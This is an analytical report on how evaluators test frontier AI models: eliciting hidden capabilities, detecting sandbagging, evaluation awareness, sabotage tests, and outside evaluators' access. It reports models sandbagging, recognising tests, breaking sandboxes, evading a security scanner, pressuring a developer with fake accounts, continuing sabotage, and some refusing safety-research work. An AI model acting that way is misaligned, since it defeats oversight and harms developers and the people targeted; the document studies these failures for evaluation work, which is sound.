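| A broken task | Have a skilled person or a stronger model solve it in the same setup |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, then test again |

Refusal is often easy to see in a transcript, but it can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. An evaluator who tested only the public versions might mistake Astra's more frequent refusals for weaker hacking ability.

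Alternative explanations for a failed test can add up, even if each is unlikely. Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident that a model can hack a certain kind of server, and it fails her test. A model without the skill would always fail. If the model has the skill, she thinks there is a 30% chance that her tools were too weak to bring it out, a 20% chance that the model refused, a 5% chance that the task was broken and a 1% chance that the model failed on purpose, all independent of one another. A capable model would then fail about 47% of the time, so her confidence that the model has the skill falls only to 32%.

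She could rule out refusal by testing a version without safety training, and reduce the chance that her tools are too weak to just 5%. A capable model would then fail only about 11% of the time, so a failed test would lower her belief that the model is capable to about 10%. Repeating the original test would help much less, because the same weak tools or broken tasks would affect every run.

### Getting the best out of a model

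In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several ways to improve a model's performance after training, and cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

An evaluator can first change the prompt, for example by telling the model to plan first or split the task into parts. She can then give it tools, such as a command line or internet access, and put it in an *agent scaffold*, which is software that lets the model act, see the result and try again. She can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

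GPT-4 Turbo did much better on a test called CyberSecEval 2 once it had new tools. The model had to exploit buffer overflows, bugs that let data spill into the wrong part of a computer's memory. Barnett and Thiergart report that it first succeeded on 5% of them. A project called Naptime then built a new scaffold of tools around it, and the same model succeeded on 71% with one attempt each and on 100% with several.

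The last increase came from *repeated sampling*, in which the evaluator lets the model try many times and counts its best attempt. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for a model on a test of AI research, using single attempts, and later got about 0.72 by allowing several. Which score to use depends on whether a user could pick out the good attempt. A hacker knows when he has got in, but someone with ten versions of a laboratory procedure may not know which one works.

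An evaluator can also let each attempt run longer. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it set a limit of 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at the limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a higher one. If performance is still improving when an evaluation reaches its limit, the final score is not the model's best.

The last step is *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on examples of the task. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this is the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden ability, and it needs only a small number of correct demonstrations. Fine-tuning can also give the model a new ability, which makes the result harder to interpret. But if attackers could fine-tune the model, the evaluator should count abilities the model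 can quickly gain as well as those it already has.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether a check for sandbagging has given the right answer. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The models did well with the password, so the researchers knew they had the ability. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered that ability without the password, as Mahran (2026) recounts in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

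A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), made the test harder. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to find those two. At first the second team could read transcripts, change the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three honest ones. When it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

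Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct demonstration of the task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance, while demonstrations of other tasks, on which they were not underperforming, did not. The honest models sometimes improved too, so the team could not treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do has less need to know why it scored low.

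The newest method works without retraining the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal activity when it performed honestly and when it underperformed. While the model ran, they set a small part of that activity to the value it had during honest performance. Across eleven password-locked models, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between the suppressed score and the full one, about as much as fine-tuning.

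The method recovered only 44% of the gap in one model from an earlier study, and it did not work on "circuit-broken" models, whose training repeatedly disrupts the activity that the method tries to restore. It also needs two to five examples of the model performing honestly, paired with examples of it underperforming. Le and colleagues could produce these because they knew what had caused the underperformance. An evaluator who suspects an ordinary model of sandbagging may have no examples of honest performance to use.

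Another method, adding random noise to a model's internal settings, has produced conflicting results. Mahran describes experiments in which Cameron Tice and colleagues instructed models to underperform, and noise significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and test. Noise also helped with two password-locked models, but Le and colleagues found that it failed on all eleven of theirs.

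These experiments show that a method can find one kind of hidden ability, the kind somebody put there on purpose, much as the auditor checks her scanner with a receipt she altered herself. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of goals they acquired in training. They also used only ten models, including those from a trial game, so they could not estimate how often the methods work.

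### When "it cannot" is a reasonable conclusion

It takes no elaborate argument to show that GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, cannot break into a bank. Models that can do part of the job are harder to judge. For these, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two questions that evaluators often treat as one.

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could get a model to do by prompting it, building tools around it or training it further. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most the model might do if a new situation brings out dangerous behaviour. A team of hired hackers can stand in for criminals who might misuse the model. If the hackers fail, their failure is much weaker evidence about what the model might do during weeks of unsupervised work inside a company, where it may meet situations the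 hackers didn't think of, than about what criminals could get it to do.

Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can set an upper bound on everything a model can do, but they accept that a good enough evaluator could in principle assess what human attackers could do with an existing model. An argument that attackers cannot do serious harm with the model has to meet four conditions.

First, the tests should be easier than causing the real harm. If a model cannot do a simple part of an attack, it probably cannot do the whole attack, unless it can take a route that avoids that part. Redwood Research points out that AI agents often work differently from people. On one benchmark of AI research, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An evaluator who bases her tests on human methods may therefore test a step that a model does not need.

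The evaluator's elicitation must also be at least as strong as an attacker's. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists they stand in for, but who would be a poor substitute for a government's hackers. Evaluators can partly compensate with access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Attackers' methods also improve, so evaluators have to repeat their tests as new tools appear.

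A safety margin allows for elicitation methods that the evaluator missed, and past gains from better elicitation suggest how large it should be. If a model that exploits 5% of the bugs in a test would be dangerous at 50%, the margin is 45 percentage points. That may be too small, because a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%.

The fourth condition is that the evaluator has reason to expect the model to try. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does not fail easy tasks while passing harder ones. The first is no longer convincing for the strongest models. Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that these models already had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires. The other two depend on how predictable the skill is, and nobody can reliably forecast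 how well a model should do at a task that no earlier model could attempt.

If the evaluator cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely, she can try to train it away, but the training has to resemble the test closely. Redwood Research imagines a developer that collects ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the others. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is among the five used for testing, the training may not affect the sandbagging. The training also requires people who can demonstrate good work, or at least recognise it. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can demonstrate a kind of attack that humans have not discovered.

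Experts disagree about how often anyone can meet these conditions. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that followed a conference of more than 100 people, described current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Redwood's position seems better for judging a particular model, because it lets evaluators give a strong null result more weight than a weak one.

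### Mahran's theorem

In October 2026, Mahran published a theorem about what a model and its evaluator can each tell apart. It explains why testing the model's behaviour alone cannot establish the fourth condition.

In Mahran's worked example, the evaluator is a judge who looks at 20 solutions to problems. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, so to him a valid solution ending in 7 is the same as a flawed one ending in 7. He sends each solution to a model, which passes if it sends back something he cannot distinguish from what he sent. Mahran calls this an *echo test*. Three of the models in the example are:

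- (a) a model that reads the reasoning as well as the answer, but always replies with a valid solution that has the same answer
- (b) a model that reads only the answer, and gives exactly the same replies as (a)
- (c) a model that reads only the answer, and misreads every 8 as a 3.

Models (a) and (b) pass all 20 times. Model (c) has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to a matching one ending in 3, so it fails at least one of them. The judge has learned that (a) and (b) can tell at least the ten answers apart, but he has no way to learn that (a) also reads the reasoning.

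The general argument is short. Let P(s) be what a model perceives when it receives an input s, and let E be the rule that turns this into a reply:

**reply = E(P(s))**

If two inputs look the same to the model, it gives the same reply to both. When they require different replies, the model must get at least one wrong, and an evaluator who tries both will see the failure. But a model that perceives more than the evaluator can ignore the extra detail and behave exactly like a model that perceives no more than the evaluator does.

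Passing the test therefore sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but no test of behaviour sets an upper bound unless the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning would raise the lower bound. If (a) cooperated, it would match the reasoning as well as the answer, and pass. If it kept giving its old replies, it would fail on every flawed solution, as (b) does, and the judges still could not tell whether it was hiding the ability or lacked it. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour has to *assume* cooperation.

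Some of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that the model keeps no memory between questions, that the same input always gets the same reply, and that the evaluator tries every input, which is impossible for a language model. Mahran partly relaxes the same-reply assumption for models whose replies are random. Such a model has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on two inputs it cannot tell apart, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing five rounds.

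A more serious limit is that a program can tell inputs apart without having any other skill. A program that only copies its input passes the echo test perfectly. Language models can generally copy text, so the floor means little for them. A model that can repeat a description of a computer network may be unable to break into that network.

The theorem proves that some set of replies would conceal an ability perfectly. It does not show that ordinary models hide their abilities, or how often they might. A model would still need to be able to produce those replies, know what the evaluator can perceive, and have some reason to hide the ability. The theorem does not apply to fine-tuning, because that changes the model, so fine-tuning could reveal abilities in the password-locked models that ordinary tests had missed.

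A failed test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a skill without proving it. Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident that a model has a dangerous skill. She thinks that if it does, there is a 98% chance it would pass her test and a 2% chance it would hide the skill perfectly. If the model fails, her confidence that it has the skill drops to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind cannot lower it further. In practice, the theorem means that she has to base her 2% estimate of concealment on something other than those tests, such as how the developer trained the model.

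### How developers have argued

Developers have often said their models lack dangerous capabilities without making an argument like this. In 2025 OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they could not do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research system solved 70% of those challenges without using the internet. OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as dangerous, so readers could not tell whether 70% was reassuring or alarming.

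Outsiders also had trouble judging how well developers had elicited their models' capabilities. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may account for the gap, but without an explanation of the difference, readers could not tell how much of it came from weaker elicitation. The models of 2025 may still have been as safe as their developers said, even if the arguments for their safety were poor.

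In August 2026 OpenAI took a more cautious approach to Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", covers models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that Astra's early results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", which does not require proof that Astra lacks the capability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and that rating still depends on an argument that Sol falls short of Critical.

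AISI was similarly careful about Claude Mythos Preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI also said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulated networks it used had no active defenders.

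### The Zero Energy test

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has much stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

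GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

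Sol's failures supported a claim about Sol in that setup, not about AI in general, and the next model AISI tested broke into the network. Because nobody had planted a way in, the task might have been impossible, but the Astra models' later successes showed that it wasn't. Refusal is also an unlikely explanation for Sol's failures, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

Weak elicitation could still explain the failure. AISI noted that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. So the verdict is close to "shown false" for the claim that Sol could reliably solve Zero Energy as AISI ran it, but only "not shown" for the claim that Sol could solve it with the best possible help. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so that question is "not assessed".

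The successes depend on the setup too. A mistake in the network's router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they started closer to their goal than AISI had intended. Some Windows protections were off, and no human defenders were watching. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings do set a floor for what the models can do in the Zero Energy simulation, but not for what they can do against a company with an alert security team.

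*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, the security company Irregular, had reached the more reassuring conclusion that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because the two organisations tested different targets under different conditions. But someone who shortened Irregular's finding to "GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened networks" would have made a wrong prediction about Zero Energy.

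Even a small change to a model can make an old failed test result out of date. No model had solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, until a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On a simulated company network, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one.

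Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Attackers could then fine-tune such a model themselves, so evaluators would lose much of the advantage over them that an argument about human misuse relies on. The Decoder reports that AISI's tests may also slightly understate what downloadable models can do, because AISI did not tune the tests for them.

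## Behaviour tests that a model may recognise

A model that can break into a company's network may never do it unless someone asks. To find out what a model tends to do, evaluators put it in an invented situation where it could misbehave, such as a research task it could quietly spoil, and watch what it does. But the model may recognise that it is probably in a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. An auditor who announces that she will read every claim filed in March has the same problem, because she can infer little about April from honest claims in March.

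Suppose a badly disposed model recognises the test with probability *r* and then behaves well. If it doesn't recognise the test, the test catches it with probability *s*. A well-disposed model always passes. Then:

**likelihood ratio of a clean result = r + (1 − r)(1 − s)**

If *s* is 0.8, the ratio is 0.28 when *r* is 0.1 and 0.92 when *r* is 0.9. An evaluator who was 20% confident that the model was badly disposed would lower that estimate to about 7% in the first case, but only to about 19% in the second.

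Running more tests may not help. If the model recognises the whole set of tests at once, the ratio cannot fall below *r*, as with the auditor's blurred scanner. If it instead had a separate 90% chance of recognising each test, 30 clean results would bring the ratio down to about 0.08. Tests that share a style and a software setup are probably closer to the first case.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

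Apollo Research is a third-party evaluator that specialises in testing AI models for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. It received two early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic's system card, published on 5 February, includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote.

In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and it expected these to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the summary, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

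Taken literally, that is slightly too strong, since a ratio of 0.92 is still below 1. But "not assessed" was the safer verdict, because Apollo had no good way to estimate *r*, and "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" would have looked like a pass if someone had quoted it alone.

Anthropic drew a firmer conclusion from wider evidence, which included simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal activity and monitoring of early use. It said this assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" (quoted in METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report). It also said the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim is reassuring only if the second is true, and Apollo's testing does not support either of them.

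Apollo Research did reach conclusions about several OpenAI models that year. *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the older models tested alongside it, and uses similar wording for GPT-5.6 Sol. These null results are about the *difference* between models. If the old and new models recognise the tests equally often, that recognition may make both look safe. Small increases in risk could also add up. If each of three successive models were 40% riskier than the last, the newest would be 2.7 times as risky as the starting point.

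Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's system card cautions against assuming this is good news. A model may have stopped recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing it down.

Opus 4.6 shows that the second is possible. AISI also tested it before release, and the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. An evaluator who used these mentions to estimate *r* would have concluded that awareness was falling. The 2.3% figure also differs from what Apollo saw in the same model, so the rate of mentions evidently depends a lot on the test.

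### The UK institute's sabotage tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, describes AISI's method in more detail. It tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and an early version of Opus 4.5) would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Another AI model played the human user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions.

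The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself
- the task, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The tests found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and judged every case in the sample a false alarm. The team found the grader hard to tune because they had no real sabotage to show it, so nobody knows how much sabotage it would have missed. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 also often refused to help with the safety research, and a refusal gives little indication of whether the model would have sabotaged the work.

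Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. AISI found no such mention from GPT-5, but it could not read GPT-5's chain of thought and would have missed any mention there.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of going unnoticed. In the formula, such a model has an *r* close to 1, and its results would look like those of a harmless model. They still call the results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage in the early Opus 4.5. That seems fair, because the results make it less likely that the model sabotages carelessly, though they hardly change the odds that it waits until it is confident nobody will notice.

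UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* later expanded the tests to 297 scenarios. Four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, never started sabotage on their own. AISI also gave each model a record of sabotage already under way, as if the model had begun it, and let it continue. Mythos Preview actively carried on 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time and Opus 4.7 never. Those records are less realistic, but because AISI put the sabotage in them, they could serve as the positive control for the grader that the earlier study lacked.

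### Fewer failures and more suspicion

Awareness has risen since then. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

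Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment for running software. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any recent Claude model before it, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

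Better training or greater awareness could explain the drop. The same question arose in another case. During an AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI studied the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree over whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

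In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become *more* concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning can be sound, even though it resembles Earl Warren's argument that a lack of sabotage was ominous. Suppose an evaluator starts out 40% confident that a model is well disposed, 50% that it has flaws it would show openly, and 10% that it has flaws it would hide. A model with open flaws has a 10% chance of passing her tests, and the other two kinds always pass. After a clean result, she is 73% confident that the model is well disposed, 9% that it has open flaws, and 18% that it has hidden ones.

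The clean result is good news overall, because it has lowered her belief that the model has either kind of flaw from 60% to 27%. But it has nearly doubled her belief in hidden flaws, which METR fears most. METR adds that checking for hidden flaws requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The *r* in the formula is therefore the probability that a badly disposed model recognises the test, multiplied by the probability that it then behaves better because of this. If the first probability is 96% and the second is only 10%, *r* is about 0.1 and a clean result is still strong evidence.

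Souly and colleagues note that models often mention a possible test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if the task were real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and explains that it may or may not spoil a result. For example, if a test measures whether a model follows an instruction to write in capital letters, the model's reasoning about how someone will check its code may not matter.

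Anthropic has a measure closer to *r*, in which an AI investigator examines a model's internal activity during a test and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for this in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model might have become more careful in those transcripts, or more reckless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

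AISI investigated this kind of recklessness after the fake-accounts incident. When it reran the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers then edited the model's notes to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, so the model's belief that the target was simulated looks more like an excuse than the cause of the attacks.

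This supports the view that behaviour can depend less on recognition than a model's reasoning suggests, and it makes that reasoning a poor guide to *r*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. The experiment is weaker evidence about good behaviour, because a model that ignores signs that a victim is real might still behave well when it thinks an evaluator is watching.

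### Tests built from real work

Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran ordinary tasks through their simulation. When they asked three Claude models to distinguish the simulated sessions from AISI's real use of Claude Code, the best was right 62% of the time and the others did worse than guessing. In the sabotage scenarios, models mentioned tests less often in the new setup than in an older one, and the researchers still saw no sabotage.

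If awareness had been holding sabotage back, some sabotage should have appeared when awareness was reduced. But this was only a partial check, because the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios when asked, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet give models such sensitive work. They argue that the test can still be valid if the same work would also make the model suspicious in real use, because the model would then behave the same way in both.

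In one kind of test, OpenAI uses past ChatGPT conversations instead of invented situations and has the new model write a new final reply. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no metagaming in these tests. When OpenAI used the method on GPT-5.5, whose real behaviour it could check, the estimated rates of forbidden content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

Anthropic similarly took 9,000 requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, reran them with Opus 4.6, and flagged no sabotage. By the rule of three, that would exclude rates above about 1 in 3,000 on such requests, if Anthropic's check would have noticed every case. Anthropic also tested models in an invented scenario where they could secretly weaken monitoring software. Opus 4.6 never did so, but the older Opus 4.1 did 0.8% of the time, so the scenario can expose sabotage in at least some models.

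Models find it harder to recognise tests built from real requests, but such requests seldom give a model much reason or opportunity to do serious harm. Suppose a badly disposed model has a 5% chance of recognising such a test, and the test has a 10% chance of catching the model if the model doesn't recognise it. The ratio is about 0.91, almost the same as for an invented scenario with *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8. A more realistic test gives better evidence only if it still includes situations in which the model might misbehave.

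In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company is basing more tests on real internal transcripts but also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as results from monitoring models in use.

### Failures that appeared only in use

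Monitoring can also reveal failures that have nothing to do with a model recognising a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the task instructions called for a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. In another case, the model worked around a security scanner that had blocked it.

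OpenAI blames tests designed for shorter tasks, which can miss what a persistent model does after hours of failed attempts. It does not claim that the model had recognised its tests and behaved well in them. This gap in coverage would have remained even if *r* had been zero. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar pattern at Anthropic, where the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review.

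OpenAI paused access to its model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. The replays could not reproduce every situation exactly, so the model did not always misbehave again.

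OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. That report is more reassuring if OpenAI would have noticed a circumvention quickly. It did not find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until the day it published the account. Those agents were running in a hacking test, so the new safeguards may not have covered them, but OpenAI had gone more than a week without knowing what they had done.

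## What evaluators can conclude with limited access

OpenAI found those failures in records of its internal use, which outside evaluators rarely see. Evaluators can test only the claims their access allows, so a report of no problems may depend as much on what the developer showed them as on how the model behaves.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises their argument that evaluators who see only a model's behaviour often can't work out how it behaves in general, but may learn whether it does the right thing for the right reason if they can look inside it.

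### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort access to the model into three kinds:

- *Black-box access* lets an evaluator send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the chain of thought.
- *Grey-box access* adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as its *activations* (the values it computes while working on a prompt) or the probability it gives each possible next word.
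- *White-box access* opens up the whole model and lets the evaluator fine-tune it.

Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine these with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information. For each level, the table gives an example of a claim that the level can support and one that it cannot.

| Level | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | "The model broke into our test network." | "Nobody could train the model to break into a better-defended one." |
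| AL2: grey-box, substantial information | "Asked this question, the model gives this forbidden answer less than once in 10,000 tries." | "A little fine-tuning would not make that answer common." |
| AL3: white-box, comprehensive information | "Fine-tuning on 500 correct solutions did not bring out the skill." | "The model never misbehaved while the company's own staff were using it." |

Black-box access can be fairly extensive. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and could see the raw chain of thought. This lets a tester distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it, but doesn't show what capabilities further training would bring out.

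Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. By the rule of three, an evaluator who can only read replies needs about 30,000 attempts without seeing the behaviour to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If she can read the model's probabilities, she can calculate the rate of a short, fixed answer from a single prompt, but the result covers only that prompt and that wording.

Even with white-box access, an evaluator can't learn from a model's weights how the company operates it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.

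Information and time matter at every level of access. An evaluator can't tell how much a developer's null results are worth without knowing whether the developer tested a fine-tuned version. Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, more time lets evaluators fix and rerun faulty tests, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

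The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but it is vague about what that requires. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to deploy a model depends on the result.

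On that reading, one developer could allow a few days of prompting, another could allow fine-tuning, and both could truthfully report that they gave appropriate access. Another standard, AEF-1, calls for enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This seems a better rule because the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim she is checking.

### The promise of employee-like access

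In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. According to thezvi, Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Some of their work concerns *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

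| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase, with a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion |
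| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Critics quickly pointed out that employees have more access than this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

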